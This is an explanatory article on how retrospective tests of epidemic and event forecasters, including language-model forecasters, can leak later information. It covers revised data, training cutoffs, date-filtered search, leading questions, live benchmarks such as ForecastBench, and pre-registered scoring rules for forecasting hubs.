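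Testing on preliminary files can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up with a finished file. Aygün and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros so that the programs would run. This does little harm when few values are missing, but in a file from the middle of the season, a state that had not yet reported would appear to have no COVID-19 patients. A program that treated the zero as a real count would forecast a collapse in admissions.

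A poor score on the rebuilt files would not show that ERA is unable to write good forecasting programs. The search selected these programs on clean data, so it did not favor programs that allow for late reports. Finding out what ERA could have achieved that winter would require repeating the search and scoring every candidate on data vintages too. That takes much longer. At 1.2 minutes each, 2,000 programs need about 40 hours of computing for each of the 14 stretches, although many can run at once.

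Repeating the search would also fix a possible leak unrelated to revisions. ERA's searches did not score programs on the dates of the test forecasts, but the outcome weeks may have overlapped. According to the supplement's list of dates, the first search scored forecasts up to 9 November, and the selected program's test began on 16 November. A three-week-ahead forecast dated 9 November predicts the week ending 30 November. If the search scored all four horizons, as the list indicates, it selected the program partly using counts that a live forecaster would not have seen until December. Bracher and Funk do not discuss this overlap. The repeated search should score each candidate only on weeks whose counts had already appeared.

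All of this depends on someone having saved the old files. Bracher and Funk point to an open repository of COVID-19 indicators from which researchers can retrieve past snapshots. Alex Reinhart and colleagues described it in 2021. Newer tools aim to make saving old data routine. EpiBenchmark, which Lemaitre, Przykucki and Liu released in 2026 at version 0.0.1, fetches and freezes dated copies of the outcome data so that different researchers can score forecasts against the same figures. Economists have long dealt with the same problem, because governments revise their first estimates of figures such as national output.

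Without an archive, nobody can rebuild the old files with certainty. A developer can start saving a copy every week for future tests, but it would be unsafe to use an estimate of the leak from another disease or country, because revisions can differ. In the live forecasts of *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the data for one disease changed several times during the study, while the flu and RSV counts for any given date changed at most once.

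### Other retrospective claims

Bracher and Funk write that retrospective studies based on hub archives "regularly fail" to reconstruct the data available at the time, and that many researchers mention their use of final data only as a limitation. The question of revised data comes up differently for three AI forecasting systems.

*Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PandemicLLM, an adaptation of Meta's language model Llama 2 that uses hospital data and text about policies and new variants. It predicts which of five trends a state's COVID-19 hospitalisations will follow, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. Over 16 test weeks from September 2022, the largest version correctly predicted the following week's trend 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the best simpler method.

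Du and colleagues were careful about the dates of their text data. For example, CDC published its first report on the BQ.1 variant on 27 October 2022, and the model received that information in the same week. They do not describe taking the same care with the hospital counts. To reduce the effect of reporting errors, they measured each week's change against an average of the three preceding weeks, but this helps only partly. In a state of five million people, a correction of 45 admissions to the latest week is 0.9 per 100,000. Averaging over three weeks cuts this to 0.3, but a change of 1 per 100,000 is enough to move a state from "stable" to "moderate increase".

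The simpler methods in that comparison used the same stored counts, so any leak probably helped them too. But the comparison did not include the hub's ensemble, so the preprint gives no evidence that PandemicLLM beats live forecasts. A journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), reports a longer, 19-month test and "performance benefits over existing models".

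Lu and colleagues compared EpiEvolve, which learns from its own earlier forecasts, with the hub, using the same five trends. In a test of 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022, they fixed each week's forecasts for all 50 states before the system received any of that week's outcomes. This prevents one kind of leakage, but they describe no data vintages. If the stored file held final figures, EpiEvolve used corrected counts to make its forecasts and learned from corrected outcomes straight away, whereas a live system would at first have had only preliminary ones.

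EpiEvolve chose the right trend 62.9% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the hub's ensemble. The ensemble's figure is suspiciously low. During the last two variant waves it was 13.9% and 16.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five trends. The hub's teams had forecast numbers of admissions, which Lu and colleagues had to convert to trends. They assigned each of the 23 quantiles to a trend and took the most common one. The quantiles are closer together at the extremes (1%, 2.5%, 5%, then steps of five points), so counting them gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes. This conversion may account for much of the gap, and revised data for some of the rest. The comparison with PandemicLLM, which scored 56.1% on the same stored data, is better evidence that EpiEvolve's memory of past forecasts helps.

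According to *Reservoir* (2026), Mantis, the third system, learned to forecast entirely from simulated outbreaks, so its training data contained no real hospital counts. But when Mantis forecasts a real epidemic, it starts from recent real counts. If those counts come from a file that hospitals have since corrected, Mantis has the same advantage over a hub's archived forecasts that ERA's programs had.

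## Checking whether a language model already knew the outcome

Rebuilding the old data file can fix a test of a flu-forecasting program that let in later data, but a language model also draws on everything in its training data. Ye and colleagues note that a model asked today to predict the winner of the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, because its training data include articles written after the final. Developers cannot reliably remove those articles' influence from a finished model.

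### Outcomes in the training data

A language model can know the outcome without having seen the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that the model can learn the outcome from any text written after the event. For example, a model trained on articles about a new president's cabinet has learned who won the election, even if it never read a report of the result. The risk depends on whether the outcome became known before or after the *training cutoff*, the date when the model's training data end.

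Many researchers try to prevent this leak by telling the model that today is some date in the past and that it must not use any later information. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares forecasts made under this instruction with forecasts that the same model made in real time.

The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access, to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They sent this request every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, before the government had published any of the figures. In October 2025 they sent the same request for every day from 1 January 2019 to 30 April 2024, each time giving the model that day as the current date.

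The researchers scored the forecasts of each month's inflation by averaging all those made during that month and comparing the average with the rate published later. They did the same with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily forecasts. The live test therefore covers only 14 months, although it includes thousands of requests.

| | Pretended dates, January 2019 to April 2023 | Pretended dates, May 2023 to April 2024 | Live, May 2024 to June 2025 |
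|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 52 | 12 | 14 |
| ChatGPT's mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Cleveland Fed's mean squared error | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT's error divided by the Cleveland Fed's | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT wrong about the direction of change | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Cleveland Fed wrong about the direction of change | 18% | 8% | 15% |

In the live test, ChatGPT's mean squared error was 0.080, a typical miss of about 0.28 percentage points, and the Cleveland Fed's was 0.011, a typical miss of about 0.10. ChatGPT's error was lower than before, but inflation was also much steadier, so the ratio of its error to the Cleveland Fed's is a better guide. On the pretended dates up to April 2023, the cutoff OpenAI announced for this model, ChatGPT's mean squared error was about twice the Cleveland Fed's, and its forecasts closely followed the large rise and fall in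 inflation. In the live test, its mean squared error was seven times the Cleveland Fed's, and it was wrong about the direction of change more than half the time.

The forecasts for later months were also stale. Alam and colleagues plotted the live forecasts made on different dates, and the lines started at about the same level and ran almost parallel. The model gave nearly the same path for the next twelve months regardless of the date.

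They also found a direct sign that the model had memorised outcomes. When they told it that it was May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%, close to the actual May 2022 rate of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the preceding ten years, so a forecaster in 2021 would have had little reason to predict such a figure.

Memorised outcomes are probably not the only reason for the decline. By the live test, the model's training data were between 13 and 26 months old and the prompt contained no recent inflation figures, so the model was also forecasting from outdated information. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but were not necessarily more accurate. The study is good evidence that the retrospective score overstated what this model could do live. It is much weaker evidence about newer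 models that receive current data.

### Changing the date in the prompt

A researcher can test, without waiting for new outcomes, whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later events. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave language models the same economic figures twice, once with the real date and once with a false future date. One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, listed the interest rate, economic growth and inflation at that time, and asked for the interest rate a year later. The other gave the same figures but dated them 15 February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002. A model that followed this instruction should give about the same range of answers to both.

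They ran this test on three models with public weights (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1), using 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date they collected 100 forecasts under the real date and 100 under the false one, separately for the interest rate, inflation and growth. All three models failed the test for all three quantities, even after a correction for the number of dates tested. The differences between the two sets of forecasts were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

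In one example of the problem, the prompt for November 2008 gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast low growth, inflation and interest rates. With the date changed to 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation and made higher forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations with the real date often seemed logical and mentioned no forbidden events, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

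This failure does not prove that the models used the outcomes. The instruction also barred information from the three years before each forecast, and Kimi-K2 often referred to events from those years, such as the interest-rate cuts before November 2008, which a real forecaster that month would have known about. When Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of answers, they found few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

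The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the models could use everything up to the forecast date. All three models failed again, and a check of selected answers found some that used later information. Part of the difference in this version comes from what the researchers call *context bias*. A model forecasting from May 2021 can use information about the pandemic, while a model given a prompt that sets the date as 2030 has only the three figures in that prompt. The same loss of context probably hurt GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts in the San Francisco study.

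A model might also react to the year 2030 itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev tried false dates in different years up to 2035, with a knowledge limit close to the models' release. The forecasts varied somewhat across these dates, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but in most cases the gap between forecasts under the real and false dates was much larger. Anyone can run this test on a published prompt in an afternoon. A failed test is a strong reason to distrust a retrospective score, but a pass does not prove that the model forecast without later knowledge, because it could use that knowledge under both dates.

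### A stated cutoff that is not the real one

Many developers avoid the problem by testing a model only on events after its stated training cutoff. This works only if the stated date is right. OpenAI gave April 2023 as the cutoff when it announced GPT-4 Turbo, but its documentation later listed December 2023.

Paleka and colleagues describe a case involving the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When researchers asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The model may have guessed the date, because newspapers had reported in October that the two governments were planning a meeting. But the case shows that a model's denial is poor evidence about its training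 data.

A stated cutoff is meant to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. It may cover only the main body of training text, while the developer later trains the model on more recent example conversations. A company's hidden instructions to its chatbot can also contain news. According to Paleka and colleagues, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

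The safest limit is the model's release date, because a model whose weights do not change cannot have learned about later events in training. A developer who uses this limit must still check that the version has not changed and that neither the prompt nor the search tool supplies newer information.

### Search results from after the event

Most serious language-model forecasters search for news before they answer. In retrospective tests, developers often use a search engine's date filter to exclude anything published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these filters work.

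Researchers took 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and used a language model to write 10 to 20 searches for each. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened and collected 38,879 pages. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the answer itself). People checked 134 of these ratings and agreed exactly with about three-quarters of them. Most disagreements were by one point.

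A third of the pages Google returned contained information from after the filter date. For 71% of questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The problem was worse for older questions, whose pages had had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

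The pages leaked in four ways:

- The owner of a page had updated it. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which answered a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests.
- An old article had new links beside it. A 2016 article carried a headline about a launch in December 2023.
- The page gave a wrong date for its last update. One page supposedly last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
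- The page omitted something that it would have included. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much these pages helped a forecaster. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer.

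That is an extreme case, because the researchers chose only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. Still, a developer who relied on a date filter could have mistaken the improvement for forecasting skill.

Search services built for AI systems have similar problems. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of Tavily, Exa and Serper. Tavily gave no dates for its results, so nobody could check its filter. Exa removed results it had dated after the limit but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. Twelve percent of Serper's results were dated after the limit. Google's Gemini model scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, much better than the prediction market scored on live evidence.

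Removing pages afterward because they reveal the outcome does not fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues note that such a page may originally have suggested the opposite outcome. A live forecaster would have read that misleading version, but a retrospective forecaster sees neither version and may look better as a result.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page predates the cutoff, today's search engine ranks them using what people later found important.

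### Questions that give away their answers

A test can reveal the answer even when the model has no memory of the event and no search tool. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer running a test in 2025 might include it because the answer was already known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known by 2025 if it was "no". A forecaster that knew the date of the test could infer this without knowing anything about her health.

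Some published tests include questions whose answers can be deduced from the fact that they have already been settled. A set that Danny Halawi and colleagues released in 2024 contained questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed by January 2024, so the answer had to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that set had this flaw. In another set, PROPHET, at least 10% of questions had it. Developers can avoid this by including a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test.

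Questions written from later news articles reveal more about their answers, because newspapers mainly report things that happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so its existence suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any documents. It chose correctly among four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions that people had written on Metaculus before the event, it got only 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

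### What each remedy leaves open

One remedy is to save web pages before the event. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes this approach in *Backtesting with LLMs*. For each question, its AI agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages at the time of the forecast, and models tested later can search only that collection. The company's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages.

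Saving web pages in advance prevents later edits from leaking in, but someone must also choose the questions in advance. A better forecaster might look for a page that the original agents never saved. El Lahib and colleagues also note that FutureSearch's published system used live Google results to order the saved pages, which could let in hindsight. Even with saved pages, the model may still know outcomes from its training data.

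Hindcast (Ye et al.) tests models on settled Polymarket questions, using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. To avoid revealing the outcome, the software checks the creation time of every item before showing it to the model. The nine models tested are all older than the events in the questions, so their training data should not include the outcomes.

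Each model was scored on 216 questions, five times with the archive and five times without it. The archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Three models beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50% without the archive, and six did with it. The archive helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices. It hurt on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs do not, but the models found enthusiastic fans and raised their probabilities.

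Hindcast controls when the evidence was written, but Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. A language model searched the archive for evidence supporting the correct answer, and they kept only questions for which it found strong evidence. This selection probably makes searching look more useful than it would be on new questions, where the posts might be misleading or absent.

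The balanced set has 106 questions with the answer "yes" and 110 with "no", while 83% of the questions in the original pool had the answer "no". A forecaster that gave every question a 17% chance would score about 0.14 on the original pool but 0.35 on the balanced set. The scores are useful for comparing models with and without the archive, but they don't estimate how accurate the models would be on Polymarket.

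Testing a model only on events after its release mostly prevents it from already knowing the outcomes, but leaves few events to test on. FutureSearch puts the usable window at a few months, because going back a year or more would mean using an older and much weaker model. Paleka and colleagues note that the window is shrinking as developers release models more often and train them on more recent text. Economists have even fewer events to test on, because the government publishes growth figures only once a quarter.

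Researchers can instead train a model only on older text. If the developers date the text correctly, the model cannot have memorised later outcomes. Ye and colleagues cite DatedGPT, a family of models each trained on text up to a particular year, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose knowledge stops around 1930. But training a large model for every forecast date is very expensive. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones, so their forecasts reveal little about what a current model could do.

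*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proposes estimating how much leakage improved a model's average score and subtracting that amount. The method uses the time between the model's cutoff and each question's settlement date, and adjusts for question difficulty, measured for example by how well human forecasters did at the time. It produces an adjusted average score with a margin of error. However, it requires an accurate cutoff date and cannot identify which individual forecasts were contaminated.

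### Asking questions that are still open

ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI notes that this removes the risk that a model's training data contained the answers. Entrants can also search the web without a date filter.

The test uses two types of question. *Market questions* come from forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket and often concern one-off events. Software generates *dataset questions* from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, temperatures and counts of armed conflict. The system collects new questions and outcomes every night. A new entry appears on a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its dataset questions have been settled, which usually takes about ten days. It appears on the main ranking 50 days after its first forecasts.

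In October 2025 the institute opened the main ranking to outside teams, which may use any tools they like. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported the first results in early 2026. The *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still first. Entries from xAI and the company Cassi were tied for second, 0.017 Brier points behind. xAI's model searched the web, made eight forecasts and averaged them.

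By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On the preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

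The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Bastani and colleagues say that those forecasters and the newest models answered none of the same questions. The ranking therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. If the adjustment slightly misjudges how hard the 2024 questions were, the superforecasters move up or down relative to every recent model, and waiting for more outcomes will not remove that error. The institute acknowledges that its comparison of superforecasters with models grows less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

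Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objected to the claim. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment had also warned earlier, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that a lead on the preliminary ranking may not last. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there, but by April three had fallen below them as more questions were settled.

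Live questions do not stop a model from copying other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for market questions, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and asks a language model to reconsider if they differ a lot, which improved its score by nearly 0.01. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' scores with the scores they would have received by repeating the price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested as of 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price. After a correction for the number of forecasters, none had done better by more than chance could explain. The superforecasters were among those that came close, so the price is hard for people to beat too.

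The range of questions also limits what the results show. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict and followed one of two templates. A high score on such questions may reflect skill at extending a series of numbers more than judgement about unusual events.

Developers can also use ForecastBench's questions for retrospective tests once the questions are settled, but these tests are open to the usual leaks. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an earlier claim that an AI system had matched the superforecasters, scoring 0.108 against their 0.111 on two rounds that had already been settled. The system's developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of the search results. At that rate, a system that read 50 results for each question would meet at least one leak on more than half of the questions, if the leaks were spread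 at random. The developers also tested their system live, but on only 64 markets, which they said was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

Metaculus avoids the comparison across years by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system in summer 2026.

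## Setting the rules before the first forecast

Using questions that are still open keeps hindsight out of the forecasts, but not out of the scoring. Organisers of a live test who decide what to score after the season ends can still influence who wins. In the autumn of 2020, several teams forecast COVID-19 in Germany and Poland every week. One model, EpiNow2, which assumed that the virus would keep spreading at its current rate, had the best WIS in the published results for Polish cases one week ahead. For Polish deaths two weeks ahead, its WIS was 48% higher (worse) than that of a baseline that repeated the previous week's number. Someone who chose the quantity and the horizon afterward could have presented EpiNow2 as the best model or as worse than the baseline.

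*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a study whose organisers put their rules in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Thirteen teams from five countries submitted forecasts from 14 models over ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December, as a second wave hit Germany and Poland. The organisers had to change some of the rules along the way.

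### The quantity

FluSight has changed its forecast target once. From its first season in 2013–14 until the pandemic, teams forecast the percentage of visits to doctors and clinics that were for flu-like illness. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, so teams also had to predict their spread. The pandemic made this harder because COVID-19 was another cause of those symptoms and people changed when they went to a doctor. For the 2021–22 season, CDC switched to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, which hospitals can use directly in planning.

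US hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until 2 February 2022, so the teams had no complete past season of the new quantity to learn from. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, this may be one reason almost all the models' ranges were too narrow. The switch also split the long-run record in two. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons but used one score for the six seasons of doctor visits and another for the four seasons of hospital admissions.

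The German–Polish organisers chose confirmed cases and deaths as the forecast targets. German lawmakers used the seven-day case count to tighten or relax restrictions, so officials had a clear use for case forecasts. But the count depended on who could get a test. In early September Poland began to require four simultaneous symptoms for a test, and in late October it relaxed this to one, so the counts before and after are hard to compare. Deaths come weeks after infections, which makes them predictable further ahead. The organisers decided against adding hospital admissions, partly because they were unsure they could get the data.

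ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, faced the same choice for a whole continent. According to ECDC, it launched a COVID-19 hub in March 2021 and widened it into RespiCast in November 2023. The German–Polish hub had by then stopped running as a separate platform, after the forecasts evaluated in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022). In its first two seasons, RespiCast collected forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections seen in primary care in 26 countries, the kind of quantity that CDC had dropped. For 2024–25 it also took in the COVID-19 hub, according to ECDC's *Respicast 2024/25 forecasting season is starting!* (2024).

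The ideal forecast target is a number that somebody will act on and that one body publishes on a regular schedule under a stable definition. None of these hubs found a target that met every condition, so their organisers also needed rules for what to do when the numbers changed.

### Places and horizons

In a week with 40,000 US flu admissions, a national forecast that is 10% too low misses by 4,000. If every state's forecast were also 10% too low, their errors would add up to about 4,000. A single national forecast can therefore count as much as all the state forecasts together, so CDC leaves national forecasts out of its main average. An organiser who waited until after the season to decide whether to include them could pick whichever average favoured a particular model.

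Including more places gives more forecasts to score, though neighbouring states go through the same epidemic wave. The German–Polish study covered only two countries over ten weeks, and Bracher and colleagues call its conclusions preliminary. Only three of its models made forecasts for regions within the countries.

The protocol committed the organisers to reporting results for one to four weeks ahead, the horizons that the US COVID-19 hub had originally set for deaths. By the autumn it was clear that case forecasts more than two weeks ahead depended on restrictions that governments had not yet announced. The organisers therefore showed only the first two weeks by default on their public dashboard and concentrated on them in the paper. They still collected the longer forecasts and published the results in a supplement, as the protocol required. Without the protocol, readers could not have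 told whether the organisers had set the longer horizons aside because of the unannounced restrictions or because the models did badly on them.

The result changed with the forecast horizon, even between one and two weeks. The table gives the WIS of the hub's ensemble divided by that of the baseline, calculated from the published scores. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| Quantity | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
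|---|---|---|
| Cases in Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Deaths in Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Cases in Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Deaths in Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 |

For German cases, the ensemble's 38% lead over the baseline almost disappeared in forecasts two weeks ahead. Cases levelled off in November after a partial lockdown and a change in testing, but most models kept predicting a rise. The baseline always predicts no change, which was right for about half of the study.

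Horizon names can also mislead. In the German–Polish study, a forecast "one week ahead" covered the week that ended five days after the teams' latest data. FluSight used the same label in 2022, when a "one week ahead" forecast from Monday 21 February covered the week ending Saturday 26 February. By 2023–24, CDC called this the current week and counted three more weeks from there. Comparing "one week ahead" scores from 2022 with those from 2024 would therefore set an easier task against a harder one. A protocol should give the end date of the first forecast week.

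### The source of truth and the date to read it

In 2020 both ECDC and Johns Hopkins University published COVID-19 counts for Germany and Poland, and some teams built their models on one and some on the other. The protocol named ECDC's data as the primary source. The organisers also scored every forecast against the Johns Hopkins data, and the overall results hardly changed. If the protocol had not named a primary source and the results had differed, the organisers would have had no principled way to choose between them.

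The organisers also chose to date each case by when it reached the national authorities. The date when the patient fell ill would have followed the epidemic more closely, but it was available for only 50–70% of cases in Germany, and Poland did not publish it. Counts by reporting date also seldom change afterward, since a late report is counted in the week it arrives.

Reported hospital admissions are revised over time, so a test of flu forecasts must specify the date of the data it will use for scoring. CDC's practice has varied. It scored 2021–22 forecasts against data from 12 September 2022, about eight weeks after the last week covered by any forecast. For 2022–23, it used data from 13 June 2023, three days after the last such week. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, it scored that season against a file published on 3 May 2024, two days after the submission period ended,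 so the file could not contain any outcomes for a forecast made on 1 May.

Scoring against early counts gives a faster result, but the counts for the last few weeks will be incomplete. A model that correctly forecast the final count would then score worse than one that forecast the preliminary count. The effect was probably small in 2021–22, when 94% of the updates to state counts changed them by fewer than ten admissions, but that share fell to 83% the next season. Since hospitals make most corrections within two months, waiting eight weeks after the last forecast week is a sensible default.

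An organiser could instead use the first count that CDC publishes for each week. This count never changes, and anyone can score a forecast within days. But it rewards models for predicting which hospitals will file late, and people running hospitals don't need that information. The later count is therefore the better primary choice, and the first count is useful for provisional scores during the season.

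Every indicator in Germany's respiratory hub was subject to later revision. The models therefore first made a *nowcast*, an estimate of what the latest incomplete counts would become once the late reports arrived, and forecast from there (Schienle, 2026, *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*). The nowcasts were good overall, although after the Christmas break some models' estimates for early January were too high.

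### The score

The WIS rewards forecasters for stating the ranges they really believe, and all these hubs have used it in recent years. Organizers still have to choose whether to score the counts themselves or their logarithms. If they score counts, missing by 100 admissions brings the same penalty in Wyoming as in Texas, so large states and peak weeks dominate the average. If they score logarithms, being 20% too high brings about the same penalty everywhere, which gives small states and quiet weeks more influence.

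In the 2022–23 season, the choice between scoring plain counts and scoring their logarithms reversed some results. On plain counts, one Johns Hopkins model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had a WIS 88% higher than the baseline's, the worst of the 18 forecasts in the table. On logarithms, its WIS was 18% lower than the baseline's. A few very large misses in populous states or peak weeks would produce this pattern. Five models beat the baseline on only one of the two scales, three on plain counts and two on logarithms. The same five forecasts ranked best on both scales, but in a different order.

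Either scale can be appropriate. An official distributing beds across the country cares about the number of patients, while a small state's health department cares about its own forecast. CDC made the logarithmic scale its main one in the 2023–24 evaluation. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) scored admissions per head of population, which removes the effect of population size but still gives peak weeks more weight. It also scored forecasts of whether admissions would rise or fall, using a different measure.

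Each extra score gives a model another chance to come first. The German–Polish protocol made the WIS the primary measure and the error of the median and coverage secondary, so readers could tell which result the organisers had promised to judge the models by.

### Forecasts that never arrive

A team can improve its average by missing difficult weeks, even if it doesn't mean to. In 2022–23, the University of North Carolina's model UNC_IDD-InfluPaint had a mean WIS 10% better than the baseline's (61.1 against 67.7), but it had submitted only 76% of the forecasts. When the researchers compared each pair of models only on forecasts that both had made, the UNC model was 5% worse than the baseline, so the forecasts it missed must have been harder than average.

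CDC compares models in this way and also requires 75% participation. Over the 30 weeks of 2022–23, a team could still miss seven, enough to skip most of the steep rise before the early December peak. The rule also excludes some informative models. From October 2022 to January 2023, only one model's 95% ranges contained more than 80% of the outcomes. CDC left that model, which was based on human judgement, out of the season's results because it had submitted too few forecasts.

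The German–Polish organisers used a stricter rule. For each missing forecast, a team received the worst score that any other forecaster had earned for the same quantity and week, and a team that missed more than a third of its forecasts got no overall score. This removes any reason to skip a week that looks hard to predict. However, the penalty depends on the other entries, so one wildly wrong forecast greatly increases it for any team that missed the deadline, even if a broken server was the cause. Bracher and colleagues marked every average that contained such a penalty, so readers could allow for its effect.

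### Data that stop or change

On 14 December 2020, five days before the German–Polish study ended, ECDC stopped publishing daily COVID-19 data. The organisers took the last week's counts from Germany's public health institute and the Polish health ministry. The switch was easy to defend because they had collected data from both these national sources and ECDC throughout the study, and could show that the figures had matched until then.

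In the autumn of 2025, CDC stopped updating its respiratory data for a time. On 31 October, a month into a federal government shutdown, the health-data dashboard PopHIVE (2025) reported in *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* that CDC had last updated its data on 26 September. PopHIVE still had trends from electronic health records, Google searches, and doctor visits and hospitalisations collected by Delphi. These showed that RSV was rising in Florida, but a hub could not have used them to score its forecasts, because a forecast of 320 flu admissions, for example, can't be checked against an index of Google searches.

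If the counts stop during a test, the organisers can ask teams to keep forecasting and score those weeks once the missing counts appear. These forecasts are still prospective, but they are harder to make because the latest data get older each week. The organisers should report them separately, since forecasting six weeks after the last count is a different task from forecasting four days after it. If the counts never appear, the organisers have to drop those weeks. They should set the conditions for dropping weeks before the test starts, because by the time the data stop, everyone can see which teams are ahead, and that could influence the decision.

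The same applies when the data continue but become unreliable. CDC asked for flu forecasts from 10 January 2022 but scored only those from 21 February onward, after two weeks of mandatory reporting, so the first six weeks of forecasts did not count. In 2023–24, it excluded Massachusetts from 9 December because of doubts about the data. Both decisions look reasonable, but a protocol could have stated the general rule behind them in advance.

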